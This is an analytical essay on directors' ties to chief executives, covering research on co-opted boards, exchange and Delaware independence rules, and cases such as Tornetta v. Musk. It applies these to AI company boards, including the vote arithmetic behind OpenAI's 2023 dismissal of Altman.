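Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that a chief executive will tell a friendlier board more and get better advice in return, and there is some evidence for this. *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* (2022) summarises the research as finding that ties improve a board's advice by helping information to flow, but impair its supervision. Its evidence for better advice includes Breno Schmidt's 2015 study of acquisitions. Schmidt found that investors reacted better to bids by companies with friendly boards when the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and worse when the company needed more supervision. This could explain some of the conflict between Lee's findings and those of Fracassi and Tate, because a study's average result depends on how many of each kind of company are in its sample.

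Another possible benefit of co-opted boards is patience, because a chief executive who expects to survive a bad year can back research that may fail. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports that companies with these boards produce more innovation, and that the independent directors who joined after the chief executive account for most of the effect. It also confirms the central finding of Coles and colleagues, that the chief executive's pay and dismissal depend less on performance at these companies, but draws a more favourable conclusion from it.

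Coles and colleagues had earlier obtained preliminary results consistent with the innovation study. Companies whose value depended more on specialised knowledge, as indicated partly by heavy research spending, were worth more when their boards were more co-opted. They held back the full results until they had a firmer basis for the analysis, so this evidence is tentative.

Kim and Lu also found that close ties could help, in this case ties between the chief executive and other executives. An increase in these ties went with better operating performance at companies that outsiders found hard to learn about, but not at companies they could learn about easily. This may be because colleagues who trust one another share what they know, which is more valuable when nobody else can supply it.

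These studies mostly measure whether the company became more valuable or more inventive. They don't show that friendly boards notice more problems. A board can give excellent advice about a takeover and still miss that the accounts are false.

Newer research has not settled whether a chief executive's ties do more harm than good. In a 2025 working paper, Hutchenreiter and Liu still rely on Fracassi and Tate for evidence that ties weaken supervision, and weigh it against evidence that chief executives who are well connected to their peers at other companies invest more in research and obtain more high-quality patents. UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* describes research on the reverse case, in which a board hires an outside chief executive whom one of its directors already knows. Neither repeats the older tests on recent boards, and the American results above on dismissal, pay,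 takeovers and fraud all come from data that end in 2010 or earlier.

### Did the ties cause the difference?

Successful chief executives tend to have more co-opted directors, because success keeps them in office and more directors retire and are replaced the longer they stay. Suppose two companies both have a bad year. The first has had the same chief executive for ten successful years, during which seven of its nine directors joined. The second hired its chief executive two years ago, and two of its nine directors have joined since. If only the first board keeps its chief executive, the reason may be that it has better evidence that its chief executive is good, not that more of its directors are co-opted.

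The easiest remedy is to compare chief executives who have been in office for the same length of time. Coles and colleagues controlled for tenure in their estimates. They also recalculated co-option to include only the part that tenure could not predict, and most of the results held. They then checked whether tenure alone produced the same pattern as co-option. Tenure weakened the link between returns and dismissal but had no effect on pay or investment.

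These checks account for a chief executive's time in office better than for their success. The dismissal estimates include the company's stock return over the past year, but they don't fully account for the chief executive's performance in the nine years before. Comparing a company with itself over time removes the effect of permanent advantages, such as a strong brand, but not of a long run of good decisions by one person. To rule out success as an explanation, researchers need cases in which directors arrive or leave for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's performance.

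In 2002, the American stock exchanges adopted rules requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly complied by adding new independent directors. These directors were all co-opted by definition, so the rules increased co-option even though they were meant to strengthen boards. Coles and colleagues compared these companies with others that already complied, to subtract the general effect of that year's reforms.

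The results for dismissal and pay had the same direction as before, but the dismissal result was less certain, and the investment result could no longer be distinguished from chance. The estimates for dismissal and pay were also about four times as large as the original ones, which is a reason for caution. The method assumes that the reforms affected both groups of companies equally in other respects, but the companies that had to change started with the least independent boards, and the reforms may have affected them more.

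Fracassi and Tate studied what happened to companies' value after independent directors died or retired. If directors with ties to the chief executive hold a company back, its value should rise more when one of them leaves than when an unconnected director does. Of the 967 departures in their sample, 151 were by directors with such ties. After those 151 departures, the company's market value relative to its assets rose by about 7% more than after the others. This difference is hard to attribute to an unusually successful chief executive, because the same person was usually still in charge.

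The estimate is only marginally significant, however, and some of the improvement came before the year of the departure. Directors also partly choose when to retire. A connected director might stay on to help a friend through a crisis and leave once things improve, which would make the departure look like the cause of the recovery. Deaths avoid this problem, but only 17 connected directors died. Their companies gained value, but the difference from companies that lost an unconnected director was too small and uncertain to rule out chance.

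In the fraud study, Khanna and colleagues also used deaths. When an executive or director dies, the chief executive gains influence over the replacement for reasons unrelated to any plan to commit fraud. They also used the remoteness of a company's headquarters, which might affect appointments without affecting fraud. This second choice is easier to dispute, because auditors, journalists and regulators may find it harder to notice fraud at a distant company.

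*CEO-Board Dynamics* examines the reverse effect, of a chief executive's success on the make-up of the board. Board independence rises when a new chief executive arrives and then declines, faster after good performance, as Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model predicts. But the change over a chief executive's tenure is small, and much weaker than the tendency of boards to stay as they are, which limits how much bargaining can explain about formal independence. These results are weaker evidence about co-option, which can rise steeply while the independent share of the board hardly moves.

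The same study found that stock prices tended to rise when a powerful chief executive died in office. Prices should have fallen if these executives had kept their jobs only because they were good at them, so the rise suggests that at least some had stayed too long. It doesn't show whether friendly directors were the reason.

Each of these tests has flaws, but the flaws differ, so if the ties had no effect, it would take several separate coincidences to produce all the results. The evidence is strongest for pay and for the link between performance and dismissal. It is weaker for company value and conflicting for the number of acquisitions.

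### How far the findings carry over to AI companies

The studies report averages over many listed companies, and in the two S&P 1500 samples the mean board had between nine and ten directors. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and their boards differ from the average and from one another. On Anthropic's seven-seat board, a single appointment changes co-option by 14 percentage points. The table above is therefore not evidence that a particular AI company's board is 20% or 60% less willing to act.

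Co-option also means something different at these companies. Where a founder has been chief executive from the start, nearly every other director arrived later, so the figure is close to 1 however independent-minded the board is. At Anthropic, the formula would count the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust as co-opted, although the chief executive does not elect them. That exaggerates the chief executive's influence unless the trustees follow his suggestions. The formula was also not designed for a chief executive who has been dismissed and reinstated, like Sam Altman, so it is unclear which of his two starting dates to use.

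The outcomes in these studies also fit AI safety decisions badly. The dismissal studies measure whether boards respond to a fall in the stock price, which is a public sign that something may be wrong. No comparable sign exists for a dangerous model. The board may know only what the company's own tests show, and the stock price could well rise after a reckless release. If ties to the chief executive make directors slower to act on public bad news, they seem unlikely to make them quicker to act when only management has the news. This is an inference, and no study has tested it on a decision about AI safety.

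The studies treat a dismissal as the board's own decision, so they also provide little evidence about a board that dismisses a chief executive and then has to reverse its decision, as OpenAI's did.

One finding suggests that directors' loyalty to the chief executive could do more damage at AI companies than elsewhere. Fracassi and Tate found that connected directors did the most harm where stockholders had few rights, presumably because nobody else could restrain the chief executive. Outside stockholders are in a similar position at a founder-controlled company. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference in harm between companies with strong and weak stockholder rights was not statistically significant.

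The evidence on innovation seems relevant to AI companies, which spend heavily on research and are hard for outsiders to understand, but it may be a weaker argument for friendly boards than it first appears. A willingness to take risks counts as a benefit in a study of patents, yet it may be what the board is there to restrain when a failure could harm people outside the company.

The research on executives probably applies to AI companies better than any precise figure about directors does, because boards everywhere depend on management for information. If an AI company's chief executive has appointed all the other top managers, the company may have nobody who will tell the board that a safety test went badly, even if every director is a stranger to the chief executive.

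## Checking one director's ties to the chief executive

Researchers who study thousands of directors have to use rough signs of loyalty, such as a shared university. But someone vetting a single candidate can ask how long the candidate has known the chief executive, what the two own together and what each hopes to get from the other. A company that asks only what a stock exchange requires will learn much less.

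### What the exchanges test

According to Practical Law, a legal reference service, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Both exempt a company if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, so a founder with that many votes can list the company without an independent majority. Unlisted companies don't have to apply the exchanges' independence tests.

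Under NYSE's *303A.02 Independence Tests*, the board must decide that a director has no "material relationship" with the company. A set of fixed rules, which lawyers call bright-line tests, also disqualifies some directors whatever the board thinks. A director fails if:

- the director has worked for the company in the last three years, or a close relative has been one of its executives;
- the company has paid the director or a close relative more than $120,000 in any twelve months of the last three years, not counting directors' fees and pensions;
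- the director or a close relative has certain current or recent ties to the company's auditor;
- the director or a close relative was an executive elsewhere in the last three years while one of this company's current executives sat on the committee that set pay there;
- the director works for a business whose dealings with the company in any of the last three years exceeded $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.

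Nasdaq's fixed tests are similar, but its limit on business dealings is 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is greater. Its general test is also wider, because the board must be satisfied that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. As written, that includes a friendship with the chief executive. Boards on both exchanges judge their own members' independence, as OpenAI's board does.

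The fixed tests are easy to apply, but they leave large gaps. A cloud-computing supplier with revenue of $10 billion could sell an AI company $200 million of services a year, and the supplier's sales director could still pass NYSE's test while sitting on the AI company's board. Directors' fees don't count, however large. Someone who worked under the chief executive for twenty years passes the employment test three years after leaving.

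The biggest gap is that nearly all the fixed tests cover dealings with the company and ignore personal ties to the chief executive, even though NYSE says its concern is independence from management. Because of that concern, NYSE does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar to independence. Since 2014, it has had extra standards for directors on the committee that sets executives' pay. These require the board to consider where such a director's income comes from, but they contain no fixed rule about friendship.

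### Listing the ties

A fuller check has four steps:

1. List every tie between the candidate and the chief executive, including ties through relatives, employers and charities.
2. Judge how long each tie has lasted and how much it matters to this candidate.
3. Judge the ties together, because several modest ones can add up.
4. Reject the candidate, appoint them on condition that they stay out of certain decisions, appoint them and disclose the tie, or appoint them without conditions.

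The nominating committee should run the check, with its own lawyer if it needs one. If the chief executive's staff run it, they will have to judge whether the candidate is too close to their own boss. The committee should put the same questions to the candidate and the chief executive separately, then compare their answers with company filings, charities' reports and other public records.

| Tie | What to ask | Do NYSE's fixed tests cover it? |
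|---|---|---|
| Family | Are the two related by blood, marriage or partnership, however distantly? | Close relatives only |
| Friendship | How long have they been friends, and do they meet or travel together outside work? | No |
| Past employment | Has either ever hired, promoted or reported to the other, at any company? | Mainly jobs at this company in the last three years |
| Joint investments | What do they own together, and has either put money into the other's company or fund? | No |
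| Customers and suppliers | Does the candidate's business trade with this company, or with another that the chief executive controls? | Only large dealings with this company |
| Shared boards | Where have they served together, and did either help set the other's pay? | Only some arrangements over pay |
| Donations | Has the chief executive, the company or a family foundation given to a cause the candidate runs or works for? | No, though the company must disclose some large gifts |
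| Expected deals | Have they discussed a future job, investment or board seat? | No |

The last question belongs on the list because many of the directors' rewards in Lin's study of buyouts came only after the deal. No director will write down an unspoken hope of such a reward, but if one answers "no" and accepts an offer from the chief executive six months later, the committee will at least know it has something to investigate.

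Donations can create a tie even when the director receives none of the money. In 2002 Oracle asked two directors to decide whether it should pursue claims of insider trading against four other directors, including its chief executive, Larry Ellison. Both were Stanford professors who had joined the board after the disputed trades. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and their 1,110-page report recommended dropping the claims. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, the Delaware judge Strine (2003) refused to end the lawsuit on their recommendation.

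One of the accused directors was another Stanford professor, who had taught one of the two investigators. A second had given nearly $600,000 to parts of Stanford that the same investigator was closely involved with. Ellison had given the university millions, and around the time the professors joined the board he was considering a $170 million gift for scholarships.

Both investigators had tenure, so no donor could easily have gotten them fired. Strine did not find that they had been biased, but they had to prove their own independence, and he thought the chance that these ties had influenced them was too great to ignore. Accusing a colleague or a benefactor of something close to a crime is hard for anyone. Oracle could have avoided the problem by asking about their ties to Stanford before it chose them. Instead, the ties emerged while the stockholders' lawyers were gathering evidence.

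### How much each tie matters

How much a tie matters depends on the director's circumstances. A consulting contract worth $50,000 a year is trivial to a retired billionaire but may be a third of an academic's income. A useful way to judge any tie, financial or not, is to ask what the director would lose if the chief executive ended it.

Delaware judges face a version of this question when a stockholder wants to sue on the company's behalf. The stockholder must first ask the board to bring the case, unless they allege specific facts that cast doubt on whether enough directors could consider the request impartially. The court takes those facts as true at this stage, before anyone has tested the evidence. A stockholder who wins on this point has therefore raised a reasonable doubt about a director but has not proved that the director was disloyal.

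Ordinary friendship with a chief executive is not enough to show that a director lacks independence. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a stockholder of Martha Stewart's media company wanted the company to sue Stewart over the harm from her personal trading in another company's shares. Stewart held about 94% of the votes. The stockholder argued that one director, Darla Moore, was too close to Stewart because the two had attended the same wedding party, a magazine had described their friendship, and Moore had taken over the board seat of another of Stewart's friends.

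Delaware's Supreme Court dismissed the case. It held that a stockholder must give reasons to think that the director would rather risk her reputation than the relationship. Some friendships are as close as family ties and could meet that standard, but nothing in the complaint showed that this one was. The court also distinguished the *Oracle* case, in which the directors had to prove their independence. Here the law presumed that Moore was independent, and the stockholder had to overcome that presumption.

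A longer friendship and a job led to a different result in a 2015 case about Sanchez Energy, an oil and gas company. Stockholders complained that the company had overpaid in a deal with a private company owned by the family of its chairman, A. R. Sanchez Jr. Alan Jackson, one of the directors who approved the deal, had been a close friend of Sanchez for fifty years. Jackson's main job was at an insurance agency, where his brother also worked. Sanchez was the largest stockholder and a director of the agency's parent company.

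The trial judge had considered the friendship and the job separately and thought neither was enough. The Supreme Court reversed because the two had to be considered together. It also thought a friendship of fifty years was probably important to both men. Moore and Stewart may have been just as close, but the stockholder in their case had not supplied the facts to show it.

A single unusual fact can sometimes suggest a close relationship, even without evidence of a long history. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), stockholders sued over share sales at Zynga, a games company whose founder, Mark Pincus, held a majority of the votes. The board had let Pincus and other insiders sell shares at $12 before a ban on such sales was due to expire, and within four months the price was close to $3. One director, Ellen Siminoff, owned a private aeroplane with her husband and Pincus. Such joint ownership is unusual,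 and most of the justices inferred from it that the families were very close.

The same justices doubted the independence of two directors who were partners at Kleiner Perkins, a venture-capital firm. The firm owned about 9% of Zynga and had also invested in a company that Pincus's wife co-founded. Venture capitalists depend on founders to let them into future deals. Zynga's board had not classed the two as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the majority gave that weight. Failing an exchange's test is therefore good evidence that a director is not independent under Delaware law, although passing it does not prove independence.

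Justice Karen Valihura dissented because she thought the stockholder had not alleged enough about how close these relationships were to overcome the presumption of independence. She and the majority disagreed about how much a court should infer from a few facts, and both positions are reasonable. Two families might share an aeroplane because they are close friends or just to split the cost. A nominating committee can ask Siminoff how often the families fly together instead of guessing.

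A director can also remain grateful for a career long after the job ends. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. One director, W. J. Rankin, had started as an assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to chief financial officer before retiring. The family had also led a fundraising campaign that got a local college building named after him. The trial judge still considered Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted to take the role of chair away from the chief executive.

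The Supreme Court disagreed. Voting to split two jobs between two people is much easier than voting to sue the son of the man who made your career. A nominating committee should be equally careful when a candidate points to one past disagreement with the chief executive, and ask what it was about and what the candidate stood to lose.

In all of these cases, a committee choosing a director has good reason to be stricter than the courts. The courts' presumption in a director's favour protects companies from weak lawsuits and directors from unfair accusations. A committee that turns down a candidate isn't accusing anyone, and it can usually find someone else to fill the seat.

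### Ties taken together: the Tesla directors

In January 2018, Tesla's board approved a pay plan for Elon Musk worth up to $55.8 billion. Musk was then chief executive and chair, and owned 21.9% of the shares. A stockholder sued. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, McCormick (2024), the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, found after a trial that the directors had failed to show that the plan was fair, and ordered its cancellation. Musk's brother Kimbal, also a director, did not vote on the plan. McCormick looked closely at the six directors who approved it.

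| Director | Main ties to Musk | McCormick's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Antonio Gracias | Close friend with business ties going back over 20 years; more than $1 billion in Musk's companies; regular family holidays together | Not independent, on the business or the friendship alone |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Known Musk for over 15 years; at least $75 million in Musk's other companies | Beholden in this decision, whatever the position in general |
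| James Murdoch | Long-standing friend; recruited to the board during a family holiday with Musk | Not independent |
| Robyn Denholm | No personal tie, but most of her wealth came from her pay as a Tesla director | Beholden in this decision |
| Brad Buss | No personal tie, but about 44% of his wealth came from Musk's companies | Beholden in this decision |
| Linda Johnson Rice | No compromising tie | No lack of independence from ties |

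Denholm made $280 million by selling some of the options she had received as a director, and called the sale "life-changing". The exchanges' tests don't count that kind of money because it is a director's fee. McCormick held that outsized pay can compromise a director, though ordinary pay does not. She weighed Denholm's and Buss's pay along with how the two had behaved, and did not treat it as decisive.

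The behaviour of the compensation committee, which was supposed to negotiate with Musk, counted heavily against all four of its members. Ehrenpreis, the chair, testified, "We were not on different sides of things." The committee never compared the plan with what similar companies paid. Ehrenpreis and Gracias joined the small group that did the detailed work, while attendance was optional for Denholm and Buss, who had fewer ties to Musk. Tesla's chief lawyer, who drafted many of the documents and often prompted the committee to act, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

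Checking only the directors would have missed the lawyer. It would also have missed any problem there may have been with Johnson Rice's vote, because she had no tie that might explain why she approved the plan. McCormick drew on academic work about the "superstar CEO", whom directors believe to be irreplaceable. Even independent directors may hesitate to question someone like that. Vetting cannot detect such deference in advance, so the nominating committee should review how each director has behaved before renewing an appointment.

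Tesla had also told its stockholders that several of these directors were independent. Partly for that reason, McCormick found that the stockholders who voted for the plan had not been properly informed. A company that wrongly calls its directors independent may therefore lose the legal protection of a stockholder vote.

Much of the argument at trial concerned whether Musk controlled Tesla despite owning far less than half of it. McCormick decided that he did, at least for this transaction. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) pointed out that her findings about the directors did not depend on that decision, because she wrote that the same facts supported the conclusion that most of the board lacked independence.

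Musk then won the appeal on the remedy. In *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay plan and awarded the stockholder only nominal damages. Musk had met every target, and cancelling the plan would have left him unpaid under it for six years of work. According to O'Connell's *Current Month (December 2025)*, the justices had "varying views" on whether the directors were liable. Bell, Kristy and Grasso, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*, add that the ruling left open questions of control and directors' independence. McCormick's account of the ties is still the most detailed any court has given of a technology founder's board, but the higher court neither endorsed nor rejected it.

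### What Delaware's 2025 law changed

In March 2025, before the Tesla appeal was decided, Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). It covers deals in which a director, an officer or a controlling stockholder has a personal interest, such as a chief executive's pay or the purchase of a founder's other company. Under the amended Delaware Code, a court can no longer block such a deal or award damages over the conflict of interest if informed, disinterested directors approved it in good faith and without gross negligence. A vote of the disinterested stockholders has the same effect. A controlling stockholder who wants to buy out all the others needs both approvals, unless the deal is shown to be fair.

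A disinterested director has no significant stake in the deal and no "material relationship" with anyone who does. A friendship can count as such a relationship, but SB 21 makes that harder to prove. If a listed company's board has decided that a director meets the exchange's independence tests, the law presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal he or she is not a party to. A stockholder can rebut this "heightened" presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts".

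If the deal involves a controlling stockholder, the board must also apply the exchange's tests as if that person were the company. A director who earns a salary from the controlling stockholder would fail, but an old friend could pass. The Delaware Code doesn't require the board to apply the tests this way to a chief executive who is not a controlling stockholder. A director gets the presumption by being independent of the company, even if the board never asks about joint investments with the chief executive.

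Under SB 21, if someone with an interest in the deal nominated or voted for a director, that fact is not "of itself" evidence against the director. This puts into statute the view Delaware's courts took in *Aronson v. Lewis*. A stockholder can still use the nomination together with other facts, such as a friendship or a promise of future work.

Under these rules, the court in the Tesla case could not have relied on Musk's influence to treat him as a controlling stockholder, because his 21.9% is below the one-third of the votes that the new definition requires. If Tesla's board had classed Gracias as independent under Nasdaq's tests, the presumption would have favoured him. The evidence about the investments and holidays was specific enough that it might well have overcome that presumption. A vaguer case, such as the one against Moore in *Beam*, would have even less chance than before.

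Supporters of the law emphasised its value to the state. Potter Anderson, a law firm that represented Delaware in the later court case, describes concern that companies might move elsewhere and the state would lose their fees. Tesla did move its legal home to Texas after McCormick's ruling. Predictability is the better argument. Under SB 21, directors can find out before they sign a deal which process will protect it. Previously, a judge might decide years later that two people were too close because they had often gone on holiday together.

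Neff, Gerber and colleagues recount in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that opponents called SB 21 unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware's legal tradition. The strongest objection is that the law gives the most weight to the tests that trigger the presumption, which reveal the least about friendship. The exchanges wrote those tests to detect business dealings with a company, and research on co-opted boards and shared backgrounds suggests that passing them is a poor guide to how a director treats the chief executive. Stockholders also have to find more detailed facts than before, although the law narrowed the company records they can normally inspect. Those records still include directors' independence questionnaires, which is another reason for a board to make the questions thorough.

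The constitutional challenge came from Thomas Drew Rutledge, a stockholder of Clearway Energy, a power company. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), Clearway bought an asset from its majority stockholder in April 2024. A committee of directors approved the purchase after the board had found them independent under the NYSE's standards, but the stockholders never voted on it. According to Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, the asset was related to a wind project in Idaho, and Rutledge argued that Clearway had paid too much for it. Rutledge also argued that SB 21 unlawfully took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant a remedy, and that the legislature could not apply it to a deal that had closed before it passed.

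In February 2026, the state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. Jenkins (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, quotes Justice Gary Traynor's reasoning that the Court of Chancery could still hear claims that directors had breached their duties, and that the legislature was entitled to change the rules the court used to judge those claims. Rutledge could still bring his claim, but he had no right to expect the old law to continue. The ruling upholds SB 21 but does not decide whether Clearway's directors were independent or how much evidence will overcome the presumption. Jenkins expects many more disputes about the law's scope.

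SB 21 will seldom matter when an AI company's board decides whether to release a model. A release is not normally a deal between the company and its chief executive, so the law's protections do not apply, and the business judgment rule already makes a successful lawsuit unlikely. A nominating committee that relied on SB 21's presumption would be using a standard meant for a different kind of dispute.

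### From the list to a decision

The final step depends on how many of the board's decisions the tie could affect. If it could affect only a few, and the board can predict which, the candidate can join and recuse themselves, which means leaving the room and not voting when those decisions come up. For example, a candidate who works for a chip supplier can stay out of decisions about buying chips. Recusal works badly for a close friend of the chief executive, because the friendship could affect decisions about the chief executive's pay, appraisal and dismissal, as well as how far the board believes what it hears.

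Disclosure suits weak ties that outsiders might otherwise misunderstand, but it is a poor remedy for strong ones. In an experiment by Rose and colleagues, directors favoured a friend even more when they knew the friendship would become public. If a committee would be embarrassed to disclose a tie, it should reject the candidate or remove the tie.

Suppose an AI company had checked Ruth Adler, the chief executive's friend of twenty years, before appointing her as a director. The two families spend two weeks together every summer. Adler and the chief executive have invested together in four start-ups, and the chief executive has invited her to invest in a fifth. Her stakes in the four are worth $6 million, out of her total wealth of $15 million. She runs a small charity that teaches programming, and a quarter of its budget comes from the chief executive's family foundation. Neither she nor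 the charity has had any dealings with the AI company.

Adler's friendship with the chief executive is long and active, and their joint investments make up 40% of her wealth. She could probably find another donor for the charity, but it might have to cut its classes in the meantime. She also has an offer of a fifth investment, which she could lose in the near future. Any one of these ties would need explaining. Together, they mean that Adler could lose her closest friend, her best source of investments and a large part of her charity's income if she votes against the chief executive.

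She would still pass NYSE's fixed tests, since none of the money comes from the company. The board could then truthfully record that she has no material relationship with the company. A careful board should hesitate under Nasdaq's broader wording, but the board would still be making that judgment itself.

Whether a Delaware court would treat Adler as independent would depend on what she was deciding. If a stockholder asked the board to sue the chief executive for misleading it, the summers and the investments would probably raise a reasonable doubt about her independence, as the job and the friendship did for Jackson. If the stockholder knew only that the two were friends, *Beam* suggests that Adler would count as independent. In a dispute over the chief executive's pay at a listed company, a court would presume under SB 21 that she was disinterested, and the stockholder would have little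 chance of rebutting that without the details of the investments. If the board were choosing between two office buildings whose owners neither she nor the chief executive knew, a court would have no reason to question her independence.

Under a stricter policy, the board would judge Adler's independence by the hardest decision she might face. It might exclude anyone who, in the past ten years, has been a close friend of the chief executive, worked directly under them or held a significant investment with them. Adler's friendship and her investments would each rule her out. Selling her stakes now would not make her eligible, because the policy covers the past ten years, so the committee should reject her as an outside director. The company could still use her knowledge of software by hiring her as an adviser without a vote.

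Advanced AI is a small field, and many of the people who understand the technology have worked with one another. A policy that excluded everyone with a past link to the company or its industry might leave the board with nobody who could understand a safety report. The policy should therefore focus on personal ties to the chief executive. If Adler's only tie had been serving with the chief executive on a university panel for two years, the committee could disclose that and appoint her.

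A director who passes the check may still have to step aside later, because a new decision can involve a different person or a relationship that has since grown. In 2024, after McCormick cancelled Musk's pay plan, Tesla's board set up a special committee of two directors to consider moving the company to Texas. The committee's task later grew to include asking stockholders to approve the plan again. One member, Joe Gebbia, left over possible concerns about his independence, according to the Delaware Supreme Court. The law firm A&O Shearman attributes his departure to social ties with Musk.

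The board should repeat the questions every year and before any decision in which the chief executive has a personal stake. It also needs directors who can replace a committee member who leaves. Gebbia's departure left Kathleen Wilson-Thompson as the only member of Tesla's committee, and SB 21 requires a committee that approves a controlling stockholder's deal to have at least two members.

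## Checking whether the whole board could overrule the chief executive

Even if most of the outside directors are independent of the chief executive, they may not have enough votes for a dismissal. Suppose a board consists of the chief executive and seven outside directors, and dismissal needs a majority of all eight, or five votes. The chief executive will presumably vote against it, so if three outside directors are loyal to the chief executive, the other four cannot reach five votes even if they all agree. Anyone checking a board therefore has to count the likely votes as well as examine each director's ties to the chief executive, and count again whenever a director joins or leaves.

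### How the numbers changed at OpenAI in 2023

At the start of January 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had nine members. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The six outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley; Helen Toner, of a research centre at Georgetown University; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a former adviser to OpenAI; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages.

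Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had all left by mid-July, and nobody replaced them. Hoffman announced his departure in March, although his LinkedIn profile dates it to January. He said he wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict with his other AI interests, but Altman had insisted that he leave, according to *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (Albergotti, 2023). Zilis gave no public reason for resigning. Hurd left to run for president.

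| Point in 2023 | Directors | Votes needed if all attend | Could D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner win alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 9 | 5 | No |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | No |
| After Zilis left on 23 March | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| After Hurd left on 13 July | 6 | 4 | Yes |

The four directors in the last column removed Altman in November. They went from a minority of the board in January to a majority by the end of March because the board shrank, not because any of them changed their mind about him.

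Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed, but the vote count alone doesn't support that, because four votes would still have been a majority on a board of seven. Blocking the dismissal by vote would have required two of them to stay and back Altman. One could still have mattered by talking a colleague out of it or by warning Altman. Albergotti similarly suggests that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop the move.

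Albergotti also reported that Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before his dismissal. One more supporter would not have prevented it, because the four votes against him would still have been a majority of seven. Two more supporters would have, as would replacing any of the four with a supporter. Sutskever later testified that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave, after she published an article that he recalled as praising Anthropic. If she had left, the other three would still have been a majority of the five remaining directors, but not of six if a supporter of Altman had taken her seat.

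Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarises New York Times reporting that the directors had argued about who should replace the departed members. The choice of replacements could have decided whether Altman kept his job, though perhaps no one saw it that way at the time.

### Sutskever's account of waiting for a majority

In sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2025, Sutskever said that for at least a year he had considered proposing Altman's removal. A lawyer asked what conditions he had been waiting for, and he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He would not call this planning, because removal had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession.

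If Sutskever's account is accurate, OpenAI's board resembled the one in Warther's model, whose members keep their doubts to themselves for fear that no other member shares them. Sutskever said he sent his 52-page memo about Altman only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions disappear.

This account comes from one participant, Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed and was testifying almost two years later. He could not remember exactly who had left the board or why, and he didn't name the directors he had considered friendly, so his testimony is not evidence that Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd would have voted to keep Altman. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, though neither gives him an obvious reason to invent this story.

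The departures can't fully explain the timing either. The four directors had enough votes from 23 March but did not act until November. Sutskever may not have known until the autumn how the others would vote, and they had to be persuaded that there was a case against Altman.

### What three loyal directors do to the odds

An invented example shows how much a few loyal directors can matter. Take the board of eight again, with five votes needed, and suppose there is a good reason to dismiss the chief executive. Each of the seven outside directors would vote for dismissal with probability 0.8, and each decides independently of the others. The chances of getting enough votes are:

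- exactly five votes: 21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.275
- exactly six votes: 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 = 0.367
- all seven votes: 0.8⁷ = 0.210

The 21 and the 7 are the numbers of ways to choose which directors vote in favour. The three results add up to about an 85% chance that the motion passes.

Now suppose that three of the seven directors are loyal to the chief executive and would each vote for the same justified dismissal with probability 0.3. The other four would each still vote for it with probability 0.8. Even if all four vote in favour, the motion needs at least one loyal director's vote to pass.

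| Votes from the other four | Chance | Loyal votes needed | Chance | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.410 | At least 1 | 0.657 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.410 | At least 2 | 0.216 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.154 | All 3 | 0.027 | 0.004 |

The motion now passes only about 36% of the time. It would pass 73% of the time with one loyal director and 56% with two, so each additional loyal director reduces the chance of passing by more than the one before.

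If the company left the chief executive out of the count and required a majority of the seven outside directors, four votes would be enough to dismiss the chief executive. With three loyal directors, the chance of a justified dismissal would rise from 36% to 71%. But unjustified dismissals would also become easier. If each of the seven had a 0.2 chance of voting for an unjustified dismissal, it would pass about 3% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the original rule.

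In practice, directors' votes are correlated because they read the same papers, hear from the same managers and talk to one another. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that management keeps the decisive evidence from the board, and that every director votes for dismissal if the board sees the evidence and none does if it doesn't. Each director still has an 80% chance of voting for dismissal, but the motion also passes only 80% of the time, however many directors the company adds. To improve those odds, the board would need a better source of information.

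Loyal directors may also vote as a group. If the three in the example always voted the same way, with a 0.3 chance of supporting dismissal, the motion would pass only 29% of the time. But influence among directors can make dismissal more likely, since a loyal director who would never have acted first may support it once four colleagues have decided to.

Directors' votes can be linked by ties that don't involve the chief executive. Loeber objected that Toner and McCauley were likely to vote alike because both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Anyone estimating the odds of the board overruling the chief executive should therefore not treat their votes as statistically independent, though the shared tie doesn't show that either of them judged Altman wrongly.

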